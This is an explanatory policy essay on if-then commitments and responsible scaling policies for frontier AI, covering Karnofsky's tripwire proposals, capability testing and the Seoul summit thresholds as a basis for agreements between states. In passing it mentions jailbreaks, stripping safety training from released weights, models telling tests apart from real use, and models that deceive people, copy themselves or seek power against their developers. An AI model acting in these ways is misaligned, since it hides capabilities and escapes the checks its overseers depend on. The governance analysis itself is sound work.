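# If-Then Commitments for Frontier AI as a Basis for Agreements Between States

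## What an if-then commitment is, and what changes when states make one

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specific safeguards in place if an AI model ever reaches a named dangerous capability. Such a model may not exist yet. If the safeguards are not ready in time, the developer delays building or releasing the model. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) began publishing these promises in 2023. Researchers and officials have since tried to extend the idea to governments, which could in principle make the same promise to each other.

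People can agree to an if-then commitment while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects models to help terrorists build weapons within a year will expect the commitment to produce safeguards soon, while someone who thinks this will never happen will expect to pay for some testing and little else. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), written while Holden Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this case for the framework as a compromise. The paper is mainly about companies and regulators, but the point seems at least as useful between governments, which would not have to settle how near the danger is before signing. The commitment depends heavily on the tests, because poor ones would halt harmless models or let dangerous ones through.

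### How the promise works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave an early worked example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. If a language model becomes able to guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, its developer must ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help from the model. The developer could do this by training the model to refuse, monitoring what people ask of it or restricting who may use it. The developer must also make its information security strong enough that no malicious actor can steal the model.

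A developer that cannot prevent the misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot prevent theft must secure the model as well as it can, and stop developing more models with the same capability until its security improves. The knowledge involved is also useful in medicine, and METR expected that a developer able to prevent both misuse and theft could keep the model in service.

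The *trigger* is the condition that activates the promise. In METR's example it is a capability, but it could also be an amount of computing power or an incident. The *obligation* is what the party must do once the trigger is met, and a *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Security against theft counts as a safeguard because anyone with a copy of the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on their own machines and undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have cheaply undone this training in Meta's openly released Llama 2. Even strong safeguards that a country imposes on its own companies can therefore lose their effect once someone abroad has the weights.

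To learn whether a model has reached a trigger, a developer runs a *capability evaluation*, a test of what the model can do. In the weapons case, nobody can run the most informative test, which would require novices to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. Evaluators instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and infer that a model that does badly on them is still some way from the trigger. Karnofsky acknowledges that this inference can be wrong in either direction. A model may pass because it memorised similar tasks, or fail and then do much better with more skilful prompting or better tools.

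The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. It found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. It also describes how, in 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, or that further testing would show they had. Doubt was therefore often enough to trigger the safeguards. This is a sensible way for a company to read its own commitment, but it is more awkward between rival governments, because a government that wanted to press ahead could claim to have no doubts.

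### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter demands at each level. The company placed its own models at level 2 and left level 4 undefined because it seemed too far off. It accepted that it would have to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities grew faster than its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It revised the policy in 2026.

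OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which grades models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or below.

Each company wrote its own trigger, ran the tests and judged the results, though both planned for some outside auditing. Anthropic's board could change its policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes the company as "unilaterally adopting" the protocols. The description fits all the early policies, since nobody had promised anything in return for them.

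Companies have given these documents various names. In a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR recalled "responsible scaling policy" as probably the earliest; the usual term now is "frontier safety framework". Karnofsky credits the name "if-then commitments" to another paper, almost certainly *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which appeared in October 2023 and which *Science* published in revised form in May 2024. Three of its authors were academics at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper called on companies to set out specific safety measures in advance, tied to specific "red-line capabilities".

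But they meant this as a stopgap until regulation was ready. Most of their governance proposals were for governments, which they wanted to be able to license exceptionally capable systems, halt their development in response to worrying capabilities, and demand security that could withstand state-level hackers. The *Science* version added policies that would trigger automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones. METR also expected voluntary promises by companies to be insufficient, and a footnote listed treaties and conditional sanctions among the ways to enforce something broader. So people were considering almost from the start that states might take over the idea.

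Some critics thought governments should not take over this kind of commitment from companies. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals written for the British government's AI summit that November, rejected responsible scaling and other voluntary commitments because they let companies go on racing. It called for developers to produce affirmative evidence of safety. The disagreement is partly about who enforces the rule and partly about the burden of proof. A typical if-then commitment lets work continue until a test gives cause for alarm, whereas the alternative stops work until the developer has shown that it is safe to proceed. Because current tests are so uncertain, the two rules could lead to opposite decisions about the same model, and governments drafting an agreement would have to choose between them.

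### What a state takes on

A company can keep a promise to pause by instructing its own staff, but a government that makes the same promise to another government is answering for firms it does not run. It must first know what those firms are doing, and then have the legal power to stop them. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues listed what this would take: registration of frontier systems under development, monitoring of supercomputer use, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and access for regulators to test models before release. Governments do not yet have all of this in place. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited information about how developers test and monitor their models. A government could therefore break an international promise without knowing it, if nobody reported that a model in its territory had met the trigger.

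A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor, a danger METR raised at the outset. States have a large advantage here because a government can impose the same pause on every firm in its jurisdiction, so that none loses ground to the others. Firms abroad could still pull ahead, and states would use an agreement to try to address that.

A government may also want a dangerous capability for itself, which is a harder problem. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned "high" cybersecurity risk to a model that could find and develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. The company treated this capability as a hazard, but developing such exploits is a good part of an intelligence agency's work. Biological weapons are different, at least on paper, because the parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention have renounced them. Bengio and colleagues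 warned that militaries and governments, as well as companies, might seek an edge by advancing capabilities while cutting corners on safety. A commitment that covered only commercial models would not address this risk, and safeguards against misuse by the public would not limit a version that the developer supplies to the state.

States would also have to convince each other that they are keeping their commitments. Even companies, which publish a good deal about their tests, face few outside checks. Bengio and colleagues report that external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, that no standardised audits exist, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found companies had kept them unevenly. A rival government will want *verification*, a way to check for itself instead of relying on published test results. This conflicts with the obligation to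 protect a model's weights by keeping outsiders away, because an inspector needs close access to test the model properly. Researchers have proposed hardware mechanisms that would confirm which computations a chip is running. These might ease the conflict, but Bengio and colleagues note that they cannot monitor for every kind of threat and that some need specialised chips.

Finally, a government can take a company to court and, if the law allows, fine it or order it to stop. No court has the same power over states. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it relies on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments. In 1986 it ruled against the United States over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security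 Council resolution calling for compliance. China also has a veto, so an AI agreement between the two countries would have to depend on what each could do in response to a breach, such as suspending its own compliance or imposing sanctions, and on whether each valued the agreement enough to avoid provoking that response.

### Declaration, law and treaty

A government can put an if-then commitment into several kinds of instrument, which bind different people. One is a political declaration, a public statement of what governments intend. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the risks of frontier AI. Governments can agree on a declaration quickly because it creates no legal duty, but for the same reason a government that ignores it risks little beyond embarrassment.

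A domestic law binds the companies within a country's jurisdiction, and regulators and courts can enforce it against them. But it gives other countries no rights, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it without their consent. Two countries could pass identical if-then laws and still have no agreement, because each could repeal its own law as soon as it thought the other was gaining ground.

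A treaty creates obligations under international law between the states that join it. It is slower to make, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. It can include inspections and agreed responses to a breach. Most treaties also allow a state to leave. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. States still need domestic law alongside a treaty. Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must accept international inspection and pass laws that ban people on their territory from doing what the treaty bans states from doing. An AI treaty would also need both obligations on states and domestic laws, since private companies train most of the models it would cover.

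### Four questions for every case

Under the broad definition in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, an if-then commitment is any agreement, framework or regulation that specifies what someone must do when predefined conditions arise. Many documents fit this definition, and some commit their signatories to very little. Four questions help to distinguish them.

1. **What is the trigger?** It may be a capability, an amount of computing power or an incident, and the parties may describe it closely or leave it vague. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities as candidates.

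2. **Who decides that it has been met?** In the company policies of 2023 the developer decided. Between states it could be each government for itself, the other side's inspectors or a joint body, and somebody has to have the last word when the tests are inconclusive.

3. **What is then owed?** The obligation may be a particular safeguard, a delay, a halt or only a report. It matters too whether it falls on companies alone or also on the government's own models.

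4. **What happens if another party does not comply?** Here the company policies offer a precedent, the *escape clause*, which lets a party stop complying if others do not. METR suggested that a developer might carry on if a competitor's work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. It was also to go on pressing those authorities to limit everyone, itself included. A state that invoked such a clause would have no higher authority to press.

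## The Carnegie papers of 2024

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the first public case for responsible scaling policies, and for about a year afterwards he privately encouraged companies to adopt them. He wrote his September 2024 paper for people new to the idea. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies, and sixteen companies had promised to write their own. In the paper, he treats the if-then commitment as separate from any of these documents, something that a company could adopt voluntarily or a regulator could enforce.

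Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, and both Carnegie papers disclose that he has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. It is hard to say how this interest might bias his proposals. If-then commitments would restrict these companies much less than a moratorium would, but he also wants governments to regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so the proposals are his alone.

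### A novice with an expert adviser

Most of the September paper follows a single example, and Bengio and colleagues still explained the idea with much the same one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause mass casualties, and fewer still would want to make one. An AI model that could advise people as well as a human expert would give that knowledge to anyone who could use the model. Karnofsky presents this as a hypothesis. Researchers were still testing whether remote advice helps a beginner that much, and he notes that strict controls on key materials might prevent even a well-advised beginner from making such weapons.

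The trigger, which he calls a *tripwire capability*, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The endnotes describe this person as having a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. They define a substantial chance as, for instance, more than 10 percent. Such figures are useful even if they are wrong, because it is much easier to argue about whether 10 percent is too high than to argue about "substantial". He gives no figure for "catastrophically damaging", though for comparison he quotes an estimate that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. Two parties could therefore accept his wording and still disagree about which weapons it covers, and he acknowledges that the balance of costs and benefits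 depends on that choice.

Once a model has the capability, its developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. This is stricter than METR's example from the year before, which let a developer with weak security keep the model. Developers don't want to train an expensive model and then delete it, so in practice they would probably have to pause as soon as the warning signs appeared.

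Neither safeguard was easy to provide in 2024. Users could "jailbreak" models, using the right pattern of dialogue to get past their training to refuse harmful requests, and nobody knew how to prevent this without making the models refuse nearly everything. Developers could instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but it is hard to find all of it, and removing anything they had missed would mean repeating an expensive training run. Karnofsky suggests testing the safeguards with a red team, a group (perhaps from outside the company) that tries to break them and approves them only if it fails. For the weights, he refers to guidelines from RAND, an American research organisation, on the security needed to stop different kinds of attacker, in this example a terrorist group. He hopes that commitments will eventually push companies towards security that can resist foreign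 intelligence services, though he doubts that anyone could keep these out completely.

The storage rule would also seem to stop a developer from publishing such a model's weights. Karnofsky sees a case for this restriction but leaves the question open. Openly released models have large benefits, including for safety research, and some risks might justify better security but not the loss of those benefits.

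### Testing for the tripwire

An ideal test would compare two groups of novices. Both would have basic equipment and public sources such as textbooks and search engines, but only one would have the model. Researchers would count how many people in each group made and released the weapon. They could never run this experiment, so Karnofsky describes a series of cheaper, less conclusive substitutes.

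The test closest to the real work gives novices harmless laboratory tasks about as difficult as its hardest parts, but it is slow and expensive. In another option, a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises participants by instant message, while a control group works without an adviser. This shows where novices get stuck and whether remote advice helps them much, though it doesn't test any particular model. Researchers can then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests, for example by checking whether a model answers a participant's question as well as the expert did. The cheapest tests are sets of questions about chemistry and biology, and most of the testing in 2024 was of this kind.

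Cheap tests can reassure people about a weak model, but they show little about the dangers of a strong one. Anthropic's tests of its Claude 3 models in early 2024, which Karnofsky quotes at length, illustrate how much judgment such testing required. People using a version without safeguards answered harmful biological questions slightly more accurately, and faster, than people who had only internet search. Anthropic had found it difficult to say what result would count as dangerous, so it set a fairly low threshold for starting a discussion with experts. Claude 3 did not reach that threshold.

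Because the tests are imprecise, a commitment can include a safety buffer, so that the obligations begin when a model seems close to the tripwire. Under its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic planned to test its models each time their "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It tried to set the warning level a factor of six below the level it was worried about. A model that crossed the warning level just after one test would therefore be tested again after at most a fourfold increase, while still below the level of concern. This only works if capabilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute and the company has put the warning level in the right place.

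### Choosing what should count as a tripwire

One tripwire was enough to explain the idea, but a working system would need several. AI companies had published their own lists without explaining how they chose the tripwires. In his December paper, Karnofsky did not criticize them for this, since thorough research could have taken years. For his own list, he talked to company teams, specialists and the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), made rough estimates of the possible damage with collaborators, and revised the wording several times. Nobody had yet published an in-depth study of any of the threats. He called the list a sketch and hoped it would provoke discussion.

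He wanted each tripwire to meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability, if widely deployed without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Bringing the risk down to a low level could take difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards there is a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
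4. The description is definite enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, a very demanding kind of test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The safeguards must be difficult because a company should adopt any quick and cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without waiting for a trigger. If-then commitments are for measures that are expensive or need long preparation, such as protecting weights from determined thieves or reliably detecting a model that seeks power against its developer's wishes.

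The dollar figures are a proxy for a cost-benefit comparison. In principle, the expected damage the safeguards prevent should exceed their expense plus the benefits the model would have provided in the meantime. Karnofsky also counts only the damage that would remain after people had responded to the first incidents. A model very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their fraud detection before the losses grew too large. These estimates concern technology that did not exist when he made them, and he accepts that judgment calls about likelihood and acceptable risk will always play a large part.

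To stick to capabilities that might arrive soon, he mostly imagined models that had the skills of human experts and worked like remote employees. Companies could make many copies of such a model. It could write code or use the internet, but it could not, for example, spy on someone in person.

### Limit evaluations

A *limit evaluation* is the hardest test of a capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so and use to make a decision. In the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Karnofsky introduced the idea because he expected the easy tests to stop being useful. Weak models did badly on the easy tests, which put them far from the tripwire on almost any reading, so its vague wording did little harm. Once models did well on those tests, developers would have to decide what the tripwire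 meant.

A model that passes a limit evaluation may still be harmless in practice, because a controlled test differs from the outside world. But there is no better test left to run, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which partly meets the demand critics of responsible scaling made in 2023 that developers carry that burden from the start.

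A limit evaluation can be useful even if nobody runs it. Test designers can look for a simpler skill that a model would need to pass the evaluation, and a model that lacks this skill probably lacks the dangerous one too. Pistillo (2025), a researcher at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, built a larger scheme on similar reasoning in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. The paper proposed breaking each dangerous capability into the components a model must acquire first. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would define the components, and companies and perhaps governments could refer to the same list.

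The scheme was partly a response to critics who found the companies' policies too vague for outsiders to check. Observers could reasonably disagree, for instance, about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means in OpenAI's framework. The British government had recommended thresholds that observers with the same information would agree on. Limit evaluations come closer to that standard than the companies' wording, although people could still argue about whether a safe task is as difficult as making a weapon.

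### Weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion

The first of Karnofsky's six candidates is the novice with an AI adviser. He considers trillions of dollars in damage plausible, based on the cost of Covid-19. His second candidate concerns governments' own weapons programmes. A model would cross this tripwire if it could raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023. A government with such a model could more easily develop chemical or biological weapons in secret, because it would not have to recruit leading scientists. This could raise the risk of war or of an accidental release. The safeguards are the same two as before, but they might have to withstand attacks by states.

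Karnofsky suggests testing for this with an exercise modelled on the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Evaluators could give harmless tasks to people with the expertise typical of a second-tier programme and see whether a model lets them do work that normally requires the best experts.

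Two of the candidates are about cyberattacks. The first is a model that could raise a moderately resourced state's remote hacking operations to the standard of the top intelligence services, especially for stealing model weights or disabling critical infrastructure on a large scale. Experienced hackers could test for it by using the model to attempt difficult attacks on consenting organisations. The second is a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new software flaws or of ways to exploit them. Karnofsky would test for this by giving vulnerability researchers early access and seeing how much faster they worked, because the capability would go well beyond what any human can do and evaluators could not simply compare the model with an expert.

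The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, and he thinks that if such attacks became far more common, the annual damage could reach tens of billions. He still thinks the case for both cyber tripwires is probably weaker than the case for some of the others, because defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws, and it is hard to tell in advance whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

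The fifth candidate is a model that makes professional persuasion far more cost-effective, for example by lowering what a campaign must spend to change one vote. Researchers already estimate this cost for methods such as television advertising and canvassing. An expert in persuasion could therefore design an AI-based campaign and compare it with the older methods in a randomised experiment.

It is much less clear what a developer should do if the AI-based campaign wins easily. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited using their models for political persuasion, but a prohibition could give the advantage to people willing to break it, including by stealing the model. Lifting the prohibition might make it easier to turn wealth into political power. Karnofsky suggests that in some cases the best safeguard might be to let everyone use the model for persuasion.

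The persuasion tripwire would mainly trigger a closer review. The cyber tripwires would also begin with a review, to find out whether the model was more useful for attack or defence. For the weapons tripwires, he already knows which safeguards he wants. A promise to review a model is much weaker than a promise to withhold it until the safeguards are ready.

### Automated AI research

Karnofsky defines the sixth tripwire, which concerns research and development on AI itself, in two ways. A model crosses it if it can do all the work of a top AI company's main capability research teams, or the equivalent, for about what those teams cost in pay and computing power. AI also crosses it if, by any mechanism, it makes capabilities improve dramatically faster than they did in 2022–2024. He includes the broader definition because models might speed up research without resembling human researchers,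 perhaps by being far better than people at some parts of the work and worse at others.

The danger is a feedback loop. In 2024 each leading company probably had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers working on frontier AI. If a model could do their work, the company could run enough copies to add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. The copies could build better models, which would be better at research.

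Progress at that pace could take models past the weapons, cyber and persuasion tripwires before anyone had prepared. The methods of AI development might also change so quickly that models became more likely to acquire dangerous goals of their own. A lead of a few months could give one company or country vastly more capable models than everyone else, which would reward whoever raced ahead with the least regard for safety. Karnofsky calls the risks from rogue AI and from global imbalances of power speculative and highly debatable. He includes them because the stakes are high and because there might be no time to develop safeguards once the acceleration had begun.

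He would therefore want a wide range of safeguards ready in advance. Companies should ideally protect model weights even against strong espionage programmes, since a state that was far behind could steal a leading model, outspend its rivals on automated research, and overtake them. Developers might also need a plan for avoiding and detecting models that seek power, ideally one with broad support from researchers who work on such problems.

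Here Karnofsky also comes closest to proposing an arrangement between governments. He thinks a race could create a danger of violent conflict, because a lead could reinforce itself and because AI development depends on scarce resources such as chip factories. He thinks a framework for "regulatory oversight and international coordination" could be important for avoiding that, but he does not say what the framework would contain.

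The capability is hard to test for. Benchmarks such as RE-bench and MLE-bench give models tasks drawn from AI research, but a real research project may take months and a lot of computing power before anyone can tell whether it was any good. Developers can also track how fast their models are improving, although the feedback loop may already be running by the time they notice an acceleration. To address this, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a tripwire of software progress three times as fast, with a doubling as the early warning. Since progress might go from double to triple too quickly for the warning to help, companies would also watch for models that can do many research tasks on their own. Either sign would require them to pause unless they had already adopted the protective measures.

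AI companies want this capability, unlike the ability to coach terrorists. Karnofsky expected developers to pursue it, and Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, describe the frontier companies of 2026 as racing to automate AI development. A company that made this commitment would promise to hold back just as it reached one of its main goals, with competitors close behind.

It is also unclear what human control over such research would involve. In 2024, scientists from several countries suggested that AI systems should improve themselves or one another only if humans explicitly approve and help. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the criteria for meaningful approval were still unsettled.

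### Limitations and the escape clause

Karnofsky warned in September 2024 that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within another year or two, and that if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, if-then commitments might not be good enough to contain them. He thought even the best models were not close to any of the proposed tripwires. That judgment was out of date by 2025, when several developers added safeguards as a precaution.

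He also accepts that no test will fully rule out a tripwire capability. People who think the risks are huge and imminent will probably find the framework too lax for that reason. Others, who doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's risks and benefits in advance, may reject the framework altogether. The commitments therefore work better as a compromise between people who disagree about when the dangers will come than between people who disagree about how much proof of safety to demand.

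Some risks do not fit the framework. If-then commitments suit sudden, preventable catastrophes. Where harm builds up through many small incidents, monitoring for problems and responding to them may work better. The most serious risks may also be ones nobody has thought of, although he expects some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, to help against many of them.

In 2023, METR had raised the danger that only careful developers would slow down, which might leave the world worse off than if nobody had promised anything. Karnofsky saw the same problem in what he called a "high-stakes, global technology race". To address it, he suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, under which a company "may cease adhering" if some actor outside the commitments is close to building more capable models.

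In an endnote he also quotes METR's fuller wording, which requires a developer to have "strong reason to think" that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models. The developer would regard this as "a dire situation" and would seek the US government's views on what to do.

These two versions would release a company in different circumstances. Under Karnofsky's short version, a company could abandon its safeguards because it was about to lose its lead, whether or not the rival's model was dangerous. Under METR's, the rival's model must be dangerous, and the company may leave the commitment only after every other way of reducing the risk has failed. Karnofsky offers his sentence only as a rough indication of what he means, so he may not have intended a looser rule. But because some company is nearly always about to lose its lead, it would still matter a great deal which version an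 agreement used.

He hoped that companies would not need the clause soon, since a small number of developers interested in if-then commitments seemed likely to build the best next-generation models. But the number of capable developers was already growing. In January 2025 Pistillo pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had said that another recent model, V3, cost under $6 million to train.

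### What the papers say about governments

An escape clause keeps a careful company from falling behind but does not restrain careless competitors. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also expected dangerous capabilities to become cheaper over time, which would bring in more developers. In the long run, he wrote, "it will be necessary to have regulation and likely even international coordination."

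The papers say little more than that about agreements between governments, and neither drafts one. They do not discuss which countries would take part, how one government would check on another, or what would follow a breach. The December paper expressly leaves aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, even for companies. The papers mention foreign states mostly as a threat, because their intelligence services might steal model weights or their weapons programmes might benefit from a model. An agreement between states could use the papers' tripwires, if they suit states at all, but its other terms would have to come from elsewhere.

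Karnofsky suggested a timeline for moving from company practice to regulation. In the one to two years after September 2024, more companies would publish commitments and learn from trying to keep them, and governments and civil society groups might publish some too. AI safety institutes could advise on where to set the tripwires. After that, attention could move to formal industry standards, such as those of ISO, and to outside audits. Once practices were mature enough for standards, which he imagined might take as little as about two years, policymakers could base regulation on the commitments that had proved practical. Until then, he thought, it would probably be too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments, though they could give companies incentives to write their own.

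Karnofsky (2024) explained this caution a few days after the December paper, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*. He compared AI with nuclear power, where engineers assess a limited set of well-defined risks. AI's risks are much broader and vaguer, and understanding them properly could take decades. He therefore wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. Governments cannot easily work like this, because every change to a law means another political battle. One option he gave them was to require companies to publish risk management practices with certain general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. Another was to set up expert institutes with limited powers, which legislators could expand if the institutes proved credible.

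Transformer, a publication on AI policy, welcomed the September paper and took a similar view of the law. It argued that companies under competitive pressure would ignore unenforced promises, but that too little was known to write particular tripwires into legislation. It therefore said governments should make companies adopt commitments and keep to them, without dictating the content. If governments waited to legislate until a model crossed a tripwire, and the law then took another two years, it could come too late. The argument concerned a government's own companies and left open what to do about companies abroad.

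By late 2026 only part of the timeline had happened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most lacked clear, binding commitments to halt development. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026. By then Karnofsky had also changed his mind about such promises. Legislators moved faster than he had suggested, and both the European Union and California had rules for frontier developers in force before formal standards had matured.

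## The Seoul summit's shared thresholds and the calls for red lines

Governments began to discuss common triggers four months before Karnofsky's first Carnegie paper. At the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for their own models. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised that their governments would work on thresholds too. Most of the companies have since published something, but the ministers never produced their thresholds. Scientists and campaigners have also asked governments for *red lines*, which would prohibit certain capabilities or uses regardless of what safeguards exist.

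### What the companies promised

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company had chosen those thresholds. A company would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

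Anthropic and OpenAI had already made promises like this on their own, but the Seoul commitments also gave governments a role. The companies would define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, the government of the country where each was headquartered. They also said their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements that government had joined, which would include any future agreement on common thresholds.

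The companies still judged their own models. They accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but did not name anyone to do it. In place of an escape clause, they reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. This is arguably looser than METR's escape clause, because a company could weaken its framework without showing that a competitor was endangering anyone.

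Most of the signatories were American, but the others included Zhipu.ai from China, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, two Korean companies, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but added that regulation would have to accompany it. METR's 2025 count of twelve companies with published policies suggests that at least four of the original sixteen signatories had missed the deadline by many months.

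A home government can contribute little if it first hears of a model when the company announces it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could disclose before training starts, including the dates, the expected computing power, the security measures, the outside testers and the time they will have, and whether the company expects the model to approach a threshold. Computing power and the amount of data give a rough idea of how capable a model will be, so officials could check the company's forecast against them and ask why if it looked too low.

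Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, accepts that some of this is commercially sensitive and that details about security could help attackers. He would give those details only to trusted bodies such as the home government. That would help a state know whether its own companies were approaching a trigger, but a foreign government would still have to rely on what the home government chose to pass on.

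### What the ministers promised

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the ministers' statement in full. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

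The first of their two examples was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is close to the first of the Carnegie tripwires, though "meaningfully" is as open to argument here as it was in OpenAI's framework. The second example was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They did not mention cyberattacks or automated AI research as examples, and the reference to non-state actors left out governments' own weapons programmes.

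The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' promise was more cautious. It omitted the word "shared" and stated an ambition to develop proposals, which is weaker than an undertaking to adopt them. It also contained only the "if" part of an if-then commitment. The ministers would say when a risk was severe, but they did not say what a government must then do, who would decide that a model had reached the threshold, or what would happen if a country ignored it. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, drew the same distinction when she said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, whereas countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

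The ministers also recognised that they had a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models in their own countries. That description would exclude a model built only for an army or an intelligence service.

China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, MLex (2024) reported. Every other country where one of the sixteen companies had its headquarters joined. Zhipu had therefore promised to consult a government that had not committed to thresholds.

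### Proposals for the Paris summit

Before the French summit, several researchers proposed ways for governments to act on the Seoul promise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that the summits were a natural place to agree on thresholds and on what should happen when a model reached them, because China attended, ministers already received scientific evidence there, and the regular dates gave governments a reason to have something to announce. Belfield read the Seoul statement as a plan to agree on responses as well as thresholds, which is more than the ministers had written. But his argument does not depend on that reading, since a threshold with no response would be of little use.

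He thought governments could start with security against theft. Most companies and states already agreed that developers should give more capable models stronger protection, and RAND had defined five levels of security, SL1 to SL5. Governments could agree at a summit which level each degree of capability required, and countries would write the result into their own rules. Monitoring could come later. At first, officials would only compare what companies had published with what they had promised. Remote checks on chips and inspections of data centres might follow.

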